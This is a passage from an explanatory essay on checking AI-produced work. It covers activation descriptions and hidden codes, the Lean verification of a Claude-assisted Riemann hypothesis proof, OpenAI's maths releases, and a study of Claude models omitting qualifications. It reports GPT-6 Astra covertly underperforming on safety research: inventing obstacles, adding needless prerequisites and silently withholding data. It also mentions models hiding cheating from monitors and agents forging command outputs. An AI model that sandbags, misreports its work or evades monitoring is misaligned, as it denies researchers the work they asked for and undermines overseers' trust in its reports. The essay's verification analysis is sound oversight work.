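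The two models could also develop a private code, because the reward depends only on the numbers the reconstructor produces. Lee and colleagues' translation agents, which had a similar reward, came to use "punk" for "child". An autoencoder's models could likewise learn to use an odd adjective for a particular pattern of numbers.

Models have a reason to use a code instead of ordinary English, because English is an inefficient way to transmit numbers. If a model can choose freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits of information. If its text has to look like normal English with a perplexity of 8, each token carries only about 3 bits. A 100-token description could therefore hold about 1,660 bits as a code but only about 300 as English.

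Because of this possibility, Redwood Research excludes such text from its definition of readable language when developers have strongly optimised it to encode activations. Under this definition, a system could not reduce its opaque depth by passing its activations through an autoencoder and counting the output as English. The exclusion is part of how Redwood measures opaque depth, and is not evidence that Anthropic's descriptions have drifted.

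Researchers can test for a code by rewording the descriptions. A third model rewords each description without changing its meaning, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the new version. If the error rises from 2% to 3%, the reconstructor is probably relying mostly on ordinary meaning. If it rises to 40%, much of the information was in the exact wording. A large rise could also mean only that the reconstructor is used to the verbalizer's style, so researchers should train a new reconstructor on reworded descriptions before they conclude that there is a code.

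To detect false details, researchers need cases where they know the truth, because a faithful paraphrase preserves any false detail in the original. They could run the coding agent with the five test dates visible and again with them hidden, then check whether descriptions mention known test dates only in the first condition. The deliberately misaligned model is a larger test of this kind. Details that were never in the prompt would be obvious errors, and counting them would give an error rate that readers could apply to other descriptions.

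Researchers can test whether a description identifies something the model uses by changing the activation. If the description includes "this is an evaluation", they can delete that statement and rebuild the activation from both versions. The difference between the two rebuilt activations should represent the model's recognition that it is being tested. They can then subtract this difference from the model's activations and let the model continue. If it then behaves as it does with real users, the deleted statement probably described something that influenced its behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may not have been using the recognition, or the verbalizer's statement may have been false. Subtracting random differences of the same size would show whether any disturbance has the same effect.

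All of these checks become less informative if developers train a model against the descriptions. Penalising every activation that the verbalizer translates as "I will cheat" could train the model to represent cheating in a way the verbalizer misses, much as penalising bad intentions in a chain of thought can hide them. It is safer to use the descriptions only for investigation.

For now, a description of an activation is best used to decide what to investigate, while the evidence should come from the code, the actions and repeated runs.

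## Accepting a mathematical proof that nobody has read

A small program can check every step of a mathematical proof, so people can accept a result without reading anyone's account of it. In November 2026 they accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved it with Claude but did not understand every part of the proof.

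The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which become rarer in an irregular way as numbers get larger. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected this irregularity with the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann proposed that all the others lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. There are about 38 billion primes up to a trillion, and the estimate would be wrong by at most about a million.

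### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files (HeadTopics, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, 2026). According to Understanding AI, that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written themselves.

The work took about six weeks. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, each applied to the result of the last, and Claude determined how many the proof needed. The note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove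 the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives Claude's answer as √X for a sum of length X, so a sum of length one million would need 1,000 transformations.

In a footnote, Alpöge said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He had based his description of them on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". Readers could trust that summary only as far as they trusted Claude. The Lean code did not depend on the summary, so readers could check the proof even if the summary was nonsense.

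### What the checkers established

Lean checks a proof in two stages. A large program expands what the author wrote, including shortcuts, into elementary steps. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the large program makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so only the kernel has to be right. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can tell whether the accounts add up without knowing the business.

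Code that passes Lean's kernel can still prove less than its author claims. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any proof described as "verified in Lean". The communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, answered essentially the same four in a joint statement on 21 November, as MeNow's *Claude face à Riemann* describes.

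| Question | What could be wrong | What the checkers found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the real problem? | The code proves something easier | The proof uses a one-line statement that was already in Mathlib and that Alpöge did not write |
| Does the code compile? | Files are missing or broken | All 175,187 files compiled, and dozens of people obtained the same proof file |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | The author assumed something unproved or changed a definition | Two comparison tools matched the five main theorems with the intended ones |
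| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | The kernel accepts an invalid step | Several independently written checkers accepted the whole proof |

Unproved assumptions are easy to hide from someone who only compiles the code. A Lean author can write "sorry" in place of a missing argument, and the file will still compile, with a warning. But Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, including any "sorry". The list for Alpöge's five main theorems contained only Lean's three standard axioms, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

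Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of the checks. A rebuild on a machine isolated from any network reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file exactly. A checker called nanoda accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in about three. A third, lean4lean, stopped on five files that reached a computation limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated much of this work. TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean* reports that nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations in Rubinstein's run.

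Using several checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. In a June 2026 presentation, Lean's developers pointed out that disagreements between independent checkers expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Extra checkers help less if they share faults. Suppose each of three checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting an invalid proof. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that all three accept it is one in a billion. But if one in ten of the invalid proofs accepted by one checker are also accepted by the other two, the chance is one in 10,000.

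The most worrying fault would be one in the logic that all the checkers implement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These guarantees depend on assumptions, but they are much stronger than a record of finding no bugs.

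These precautions are more important when an AI system wrote the proof. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". A system that searches for anything the kernel will accept could find and exploit a bug, just as coding agents find ways around their tests. The checkers therefore worked on an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original files could not run.

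The proof passed all of these tests and is correct. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes that the proof does not automatically cover wider classes of functions.

### Making the proof readable

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had released only code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he said this had been a joke and apologised for the confusion (Techno-Science, 2026). The code really was enormous, partly because it was untidy. Alpöge admitted on 24 November that it "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up before posting it.

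On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions made with Claude's help. One, designed mainly for readability, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines. Both prove the same results as the original, and Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day.

A specialist who spent one minute on each line and worked 40 hours a week would need about 139 years to read the original, about two years and five months to read the readable version, and about 32 weeks to read the compact version. The compact version is not necessarily the best choice, because a shorter line of code can take much longer to understand. Someone would have to test the readable and compact versions on readers to find out which teaches them more.

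Shortening a formal proof is safer than shortening prose, because the Lean kernel rejects a proof that lacks a necessary step, whereas a model summarising its reasoning can leave out the decisive step without anyone noticing. Developers can let a model simplify the code as aggressively as they like, provided that they rerun the checks and compare the final theorems with the original ones.

With the help of Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, Rubinstein is writing an explanation of the proof in English, which the kernel can't check. The second version, dated 22 November, has 265 pages, and several intermediate results in it still lack a proof that researchers can readily follow. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) still cited the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human fully understands the proof.

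Even a finished explanation could be wrong about how the proof works, because it was written with help from the same kinds of model that can misreport their coding. Putting the name of the corresponding Lean theorem beside each important claim would let a specialist check each claim against its theorem. Readers could also test the explanation by trying to adapt the argument to another function without going back to the code. If they succeed, the explanation has probably captured the main idea.

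The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a very different proof on the day Alpöge's became public. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and the draft was more than 900 pages long. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Mathematicians thus had a computer-checked proof that nobody fully understood and a second proof that its author could explain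 but nobody had yet shown to be correct.

### OpenAI's releases

OpenAI has published its mathematics with varying amounts of help for the reader. In May it released an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians wrote companion remarks that gave other specialists a human guide to the proof. According to Lean's news page, a 1.2-million-line Lean proof came only in July, so people understood the argument before a computer checked it. By August OpenAI listed five papers by other researchers that followed from this work.

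In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a manuscript, a Lean certificate and a model's narration of its thinking for each result. An internal version of Astra produced the arguments, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness but does not claim human authorship, which it says would misrepresent how the results were produced.

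Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, considers this good order but not yet good practice. The manuscripts name nobody, so a reader who gets stuck has no one to write to. Alpöge's release was far less readable, but it had an author people could ask. Collas also notes that OpenAI's narration for one result, about non-sofic groups, relies on an unrefereed preprint with typographical errors. A Lean certificate can remove this worry only if it also proves the borrowed result rather than assuming it.

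Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that OpenAI released 719 manuscripts in October. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results in the release, which mathematicians call "The Drop". According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, understanding a new result well enough to be confident in it can take months or years. If each manuscript took one specialist three months, reading them all would take about 180 years of work.

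On 29 October leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London. Many complained that AI companies were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while withholding details of other results. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), they think this secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress. OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, but kept the 1,147-page document private. A committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with it and wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

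OpenAI had partly answered such complaints in August. It said that it respected its critics, including the signers of the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, and that a technology company could not settle these questions alone. It hoped that mathematicians would put the results in context and develop the ideas behind them.

Collas objects to this division of labour. Computers have made it easy to take responsibility for correctness, but explaining a proof, teaching it and connecting it with other work still takes people years, and the companies don't pay for that. Tao made a related criticism in an October lecture, calling further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to mathematics. OpenAI's answer addresses responsibility for errors but leaves mathematicians with most of the work of understanding.

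Lean may also encourage researchers to postpone their explanations. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that people now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Once they have the credit, they have less reason to finish the write-up.

### When the certificate and the claim differ

A checker can establish that code proves a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means.

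For the Riemann hypothesis, the comparison is fairly easy. Mathlib's statement amounts to this:

if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The exception for 1 may look suspicious because the usual wording doesn't include it. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function has to return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there. The exception keeps that value from affecting the hypothesis.

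The statement also depends on the definition of ζ. If someone defined ζ(s) as 1 for every s, the function would have no zeros, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would have a one-line proof that every checker would accept. In 2025 members of the Lean community discussed a claimed result about the hypothesis whose code labelled its zeta function a stub, or placeholder.

There are several reasons to trust the definition in Alpöge's proof. Loeffler and Stoll had already described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody wrote it to make this proof easier. The same project used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result about primes. That proof would probably have failed if the definitions had been wrong. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof could establish other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

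The agent that hard-coded five dates could also obtain a formal certificate. The statement "the function returns the correct number for each of the five listed dates" is true, and a kernel would accept its proof. A team that saw only the words "formally verified" would not know whether the function works for any other date.

*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, but that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a proof. That is true for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and uses well-tested definitions. The difference is smaller when the problem needs long new definitions, because these can contain unnoticed errors.

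OpenAI's Yang–Mills result shows how a valid proof can fall short of the claim people make for it. OpenAI described the result as part of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem. After the committee released the Lean code, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem expressly excludes "weak-existence" as a solution unless further work establishes the properties of the limit. A proof of weak existence shows, roughly, that a sequence of approximate theories has some limit, without showing that the limit behaves as the problem requires. Woit says that OpenAI proved weak existence and did not separately establish the required properties. The post is openly hostile to OpenAI, but a reader can check the objection by comparing the theorem with the official description.

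In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

If OpenAI is right, the theorem holds, but the certificate doesn't verify the paper's argument. A mathematician who uses an intermediate step from the paper may be relying on something no computer has checked. People who use such a release therefore need to know whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the readable proof is the one that passed the check.

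### Does anyone need to understand it?

Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone in a library of every possible book who had found the volume containing the proof and taken it off the shelf. Hindustan Times also quotes Calegari as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

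Philosophers began debating such cases after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a traditional proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced. Nobody could do this with the four-colour proof. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they come to accept "Simon says" as a proof. People have better reasons to trust a computer than the Martians have to trust Simon, but Tymoczko thought those reasons were evidence about machines, so accepting the result made mathematics partly an experimental science.

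Alpöge's 17 million lines are not surveyable, but mathematicians already relied on fallible checking when people did it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales then spent more than a decade getting a computer to check it. In a 1980 reply to Tymoczko, Paul Teller argued that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. Lean strengthens this argument, because a specialist can survey its small kernel even if nobody can survey the proof.

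John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is about relying on other people's evidence. One of its examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or vouched for every part of it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things for which only others have the evidence, or a community can know something that no member knows individually. Someone understood each part of the physics experiment, but there may be parts of Alpöge's Riemann proof that nobody has understood.

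Most people who accept the proof have never run a checker, so they still depend on testimony. They trust Sutherland, Rubinstein and the Lean developers to have run one and to have reported the results honestly. But this testimony is unusually easy to test, since anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the checks without Anthropic's permission.

Fields Medallist William Thurston held that the main aim of mathematicians was understanding rather than correctness. In a 1994 essay quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, he wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". He thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem came mostly from a desire to understand it and had little to do with doubts about its truth.

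Reactions to the Riemann proof fit this description well. Nearly everyone already expected the hypothesis to be true. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao said mathematicians had learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it so far. By Thurston's standard, the shorter versions and Rubinstein's account may matter more than the original release.

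Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain how the process works. Alvin Goldman set out this view in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), arguing that people can trust a simulation they can't follow if its methods have been properly tested and have a good record. The case for trusting the proof checker Lean is stronger, because its rules are exact and independent programs can repeat every check.

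This is a good answer to Tymoczko, but it doesn't address Thurston's concern, because a reliable process can establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. It also applies only to tasks on which the process is reliable. Lean's record is evidence that it checks logical steps correctly, but not that a definition is appropriate or that Claude's English summary is faithful. The answer is weaker outside mathematics, because medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean.

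The kind of trust people need depends on what they want to do with the theorem. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to work only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. That guarantee now holds, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing anything about chains of transformations. The programmer still needs to know exactly which theorem the checkers certified, because results that assume the hypothesis for wider classes of functions remain unproved. Alpöge expects the method to work for some of those functions, given more time. A mathematician who wants to extend the method has to understand why it works, or have another machine find a proof.

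## Judging an AI-written report of research

Lean could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because everything the proof depends on was in the code. An experimental result also depends on what happened in the laboratory, what measurements the researchers discarded, and how many analyses they tried before the one they reported. No program can certify that a report describes all of this correctly, or that the conclusion holds under conditions nobody tested.

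*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The *claim* is what the report states. The *artefact* is what a computer runs to check the claim, such as a statistical script, and the *verdict* is the output, such as "p < 0.05". A good statistics package ensures that the verdict follows from the script and the data, but it can't show that the script left out half the patients or used a different test from the one in the report.

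The data may also be wrong. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers it an advantage of science that nature doesn't try to deceive anyone, but readers of an AI-written report see only an account of nature, which may leave out something important. If a clear sentence lacks a necessary qualification, readers have no reason to look further, whereas jargon at least makes them aware that they haven't understood.

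### A qualification in the wrong file

*Editorial routing shapes how computational results are qualified in AI-assisted scientific writing* (Kim, 2026) tested whether a routine filing instruction can remove such a qualification. Kim gave Claude models the results of twelve simulations of a porous material that absorbs water. All twelve used reasonable settings, but their estimates of how readily the material takes up water at low pressure differed by a factor of about 80. The manuscript would report only the estimate closest to the experimental measurement. Because that estimate was chosen for its closeness to the measurement, the agreement between them was not independent evidence that its settings were right.

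Each model added a sentence of at most 25 words to the manuscript and wrote a note for the research group's repository. In some sessions, Kim also told the model to put the detailed comparison of settings in the repository or somewhere else, which still allowed a brief warning in the manuscript. The table shows how many of 30 sentences gave a figure for either the estimate's difference from the experiment or the variation among the twelve settings.

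| Where Kim told the model to put the detailed comparison | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 30 | 30 |
| The group's repository | 0 | 23 |
| Supporting Information, published with the paper | 13 | 23 |
| The model's own working notes | 28 | 30 |
| The repository, with the reminder "Be accurate and complete" | 0 | 27 of 29 |
| The repository, with a rule about qualifications | 25 | 30 |

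In 29 of the 30 sessions where Sonnet 5 omitted the figures from the manuscript, it put them in the repository. An auditor who checked only whether the information existed would have found almost nothing wrong. Telling the models whether readers could open the repository made little difference.

Under the rule in the last row, if a qualification changes how people should read a value, the model had to keep it next to that value. This rule worked much better for Sonnet 5 than the general reminder did, but it was also longer, so the comparison doesn't show that being more specific caused the improvement.

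The drop from 30 to 0 overstates what Sonnet 5's readers lost. Of the 30 original sentences, 22 quantified only the difference from the experiment, a comparison the manuscript's table already contained. The table did not show the eightyfold variation. Sonnet 5 quantified this variation in only eight sentences without the filing instruction, and in none when the comparison went to the repository. The model therefore usually left out the more important qualification even before Kim added the instruction. Opus 5 did better, since all 23 of its remaining qualifications covered the variation.

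When the models had more space, up to 120 words, every paragraph included some numerical qualification. But Sonnet 5 summarised the variation less often with the filing instruction (24 paragraphs) than without it (30 of 30), and the special rule didn't improve this.

Kim found a similar effect with invented data in which half the methods reversed the order of two materials. Opus 5 pointed out the reversal in 16 of 30 sentences without the filing instruction and in none with it. All the models came from one company, and Kim didn't test human writers, who might also have taken the instruction as a reason to leave the warning out. The experiments still show that a report can omit a qualification without anyone intending to hide it.

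### When the work itself is worse than it looks

In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious problem. GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the disclosure at length. OpenAI's researchers had noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One project was stuck for days until the researchers switched to another model.

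*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The code in each pair was technically the same, and OpenAI changed only the names, comments and documentation so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

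Reading the chain of thought would not have revealed most of the problem. The gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed open refusals, and 4.7 after it also removed runs in which Astra wrote that it would withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This links the doubts to the poor work, but doesn't prove that they caused it.

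OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. A model could reasonably object to some of these tasks, such as training another model to evade monitoring. But as the researcher Neel Nanda pointed out, an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help.

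Training may have encouraged the model to give less help without saying so. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the graders used in reinforcement learning scored this higher than either refusing openly or doing the complete job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour.

In employees' everyday use, Astra's chain of thought contained a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These rates are probably underestimates, since Astra often did worse work without writing down any such decision. In one case, a researcher asked for data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention the omission in its summary.

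Such behaviour makes reports of failure especially hard to interpret. Suppose half of the techniques a laboratory tries work, and an agent that makes a full effort gets a working technique to succeed 90% of the time. If techniques that don't work never appear to succeed, a reported failure leaves about a 9% chance that the technique works. If the agent quietly makes less effort and succeeds with only 60% of the working techniques, the chance is about 29%, even though its report could be exactly the same.

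When an AI agent reports an important failure, a laboratory should have a different model or a person repeat the attempt before abandoning the idea. It can also give the agent some tasks with known solutions to measure how often it wrongly reports that something can't be done.

The problem also occurs outside safety research. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI dropped its plan to release that model in October. One of several reasons was that the model sometimes failed in tests to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

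### What raises scientists' trust

In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) studied what scientists look at when deciding whether to believe an AI system's result. Ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue each used Anthropic's Claude Science on their own data for about an hour while the researchers watched. An agent wrote and ran the analysis, and a second model flagged possible errors. Afterwards, the biologists rated how much some of the available material had increased their trust.

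| Material | Average increase in trust, from 1 to 5 | Times the biologists consulted it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language explanation | 3.90 | 50 |
| Code | 3.62 | 31 |
| Reviewing agent's checks | 3.11 | 18 |
| Images of the tissue | Not asked | 101 |
| Plots and tables | Not asked | 33 |

The plain-language explanation got the highest rating, but all ten biologists thought an explanation and code were not enough without an image or plot. The average ratings are also rough. For example, nine people rated the reviewing agent's checks, but only seven reported seeing them.

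The biologists had good reason to want images, because an image of the tissue let them compare the result with something the agent hadn't written. One of them suspected a mistake, opened the raw data in a familiar image viewer, and found that the agent had been right. Such a view could be hard to get, since none of the agent's 75 visualisations was interactive. Another biologist needed 24 minutes after the first failed attempt to get a usable one.

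An expert can look at an image and still miss an error. A biologist with five years' experience saw some unusually large cells and concluded that the tissue had big cells, when the agent had actually used an unsuitable method to outline them. Hugie and colleagues did not check whether the analyses were correct, so the ratings can't show whether the biologists trusted the right results.

Rosbach and colleagues compared trust with accuracy in a study where 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. The experts gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these matched their own initial errors. A second opinion from an AI system can therefore make people more confident in a mistake. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations whether or not the recommendations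 were correct. A high trust rating for explanations is therefore not evidence that they help people detect errors.

Good prose can also increase trust. In Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), *LLM or Human?*, 69 readers with training in statistics or computer science rated different abstracts of the same machine learning papers. They rated human-written abstracts edited by a model as more trustworthy than the originals, and rated abstracts written entirely by the model lowest. The readers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts involved a model, but their beliefs about this affected their ratings.

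### Checking one claim

Readers need a way to check a report that doesn't depend on how convincing it seems. They rarely have time to check everything, so they should start with the claim that matters most to their decision:

1. Copy the claim exactly before looking at the evidence, so that an easier claim can't take its place.
2. Trace each part of it to data, code, a logged run or a published source.
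3. Rerun the step that decides the conclusion.
4. Ask for the failed attempts and compare the answer with the log.
5. Look for conditions that would change how a reader understands the result.

Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory robot and reports, "Compound K increased yeast growth by 18% (p = 0.03)." The p-value means that if the compound had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 3% of the time.

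The reader traces the 18% to the data and finds eight cultures with the compound and eight without. But the script uses only six of the treated cultures. On average, those six grew 18% more than the untreated cultures, while the two that the script leaves out grew 18% less.

The result depends mostly on leaving out those two cultures, so the reader reruns the analysis with them included. The treated average falls to 109, and the p-value rises to about 0.3. The original analysis could still be right if, for example, a test before the measurements had shown that the two cultures were contaminated. If the system removed them after a disappointing first analysis, the 18% is not good evidence.

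The reader can also test whether the script uses the data. Eigner and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and running the check again. The reader could swap the labels on the treated and untreated cultures in the original analysis. The script should then report a decrease of about 15%, since 100 is about 15% less than 118. If it still reports an 18% increase, something is wrong.

When the reader asks about failed attempts, the log shows that the system tried four other doses and found no clear effect. If the compound does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of five doses gives a p-value of 0.03 or less is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The robot and the computer should produce the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. An agent's own list of what it ran isn't enough, because the agents in the July attack forged command outputs.

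Finally, the reader finds that all the cultures were of one yeast strain, grown at one temperature. A more accurate report would be: "At one of five doses, treated cultures of one yeast strain grew 9% more than untreated ones, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3). The difference was 18% when two low-growth cultures were excluded." This version is less impressive and only slightly harder to read.

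Rerunning the script only checks the analysis. To test whether the compound works, someone has to decide what would justify excluding a culture, then grow new cultures at the chosen dose.

Eigner and colleagues describe a longer audit that an AI system can carry out for most claims, with people making the decisions that require judgment. The auditor receives the claim, its source and the final files, but not the reasoning of the system that produced them, so it can't mistake that reasoning for evidence. It also translates each script back into a plain sentence. For the yeast script, this might be "Compares six of the eight treated cultures with all the untreated ones", which shows that two treated cultures were left out.

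They also warn that agreement between AI systems doesn't show that a check addressed the right claim, because two systems can misread the claim in the same way. A second model's approval would therefore not settle the yeast question. Their demonstration covers only two mathematical claims, one of which was ambiguous. The tools refuted one reading and proved the other. The audit is sensibly designed, but the demonstration doesn't show how well it works on experiments.

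### Linking two records

Much of this checking would be easier if the report came with a machine-readable record. King says AI systems that do science should keep formal scientific records and complete *provenance*, the history of where the data came from and what the system did to them. One way to do this is to keep two linked records, a short report for people and a detailed record for machines.

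Each number in the report would link to an entry in the machine record that lists the data file, code version, settings, exclusions and run that produced it. A program could then check the numbers against the record and list every run and measurement the report leaves out. For the yeast report, it would find the two missing cultures and the four other doses within seconds. A person would still have to decide whether the omissions matter.

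The machine record should also show who made each decision. Eigner and colleagues propose recording this in a separate report on the collaboration. If a researcher told the system to remove the two cultures because they were contaminated, the reader can ask that researcher for evidence of the contamination. If the system removed them on its own, somebody needs to review the decision.

The main danger of this arrangement is the one in Kim's experiment, where Sonnet 5 had a second place for the details and put the warning there too. The report therefore needs a rule like Kim's, which keeps essential qualifications next to the result. To test the rule, someone can give readers only the report and ask what they conclude. If they think the system tested only one dose when it tested several, the report has failed, even if the machine record lists every dose.

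### Leaving the interpretation to AI

Even a perfectly checked report may, like the Riemann proof, fail to show anyone why its result is true. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that science would then lose one of its main aims. People can know something by trusting what someone else tells them, but to understand it they have to grasp it themselves. If AI systems did all the interpreting, science could accumulate correct answers that nobody could explain, challenge or teach.

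Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, writes that even chess grandmasters can't always explain a strong program's move, but they trust it because the program wins. Jeannot thinks scientists need more than a good track record from AI, because a theory they understand helps them find errors, think of new hypotheses and recognise when the theory no longer applies.

One objection is that scientists already depend on one another in this way, as in the physics paper with 99 authors. Heidari and Mohseni reply that others can question a human colleague who understands the work and hold that person responsible. If only an AI system understands the work, there is no such person to question or hold responsible.

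A better reply is that people often benefit from discoveries long before anyone can explain them. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and the same is still true of lithium. If AI can find a cure years earlier, people could die while they wait for human scientists to interpret it.

Heidari and Mohseni largely accept this. They would let doctors use a treatment that had succeeded in clinical trials, but it would be labelled in the scientific record as verified and not yet understood, and explaining it would be a priority. They admit that money spent on explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent on finding another.

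The label is a good compromise, but it depends on people being able to verify the result. A proof checker can verify a proof for mathematicians who don't understand it. Checking a laboratory result takes some understanding. Someone has to know that contamination can slow the growth of yeast, or recognize that the cells in a tissue are larger than they should be. If scientists left all interpretation to AI, they would gradually lose the knowledge they need to check its reports. A clinical trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, but the people who run the trial still have to understand what could make its result misleading.

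## Writing a reporting requirement that can be checked

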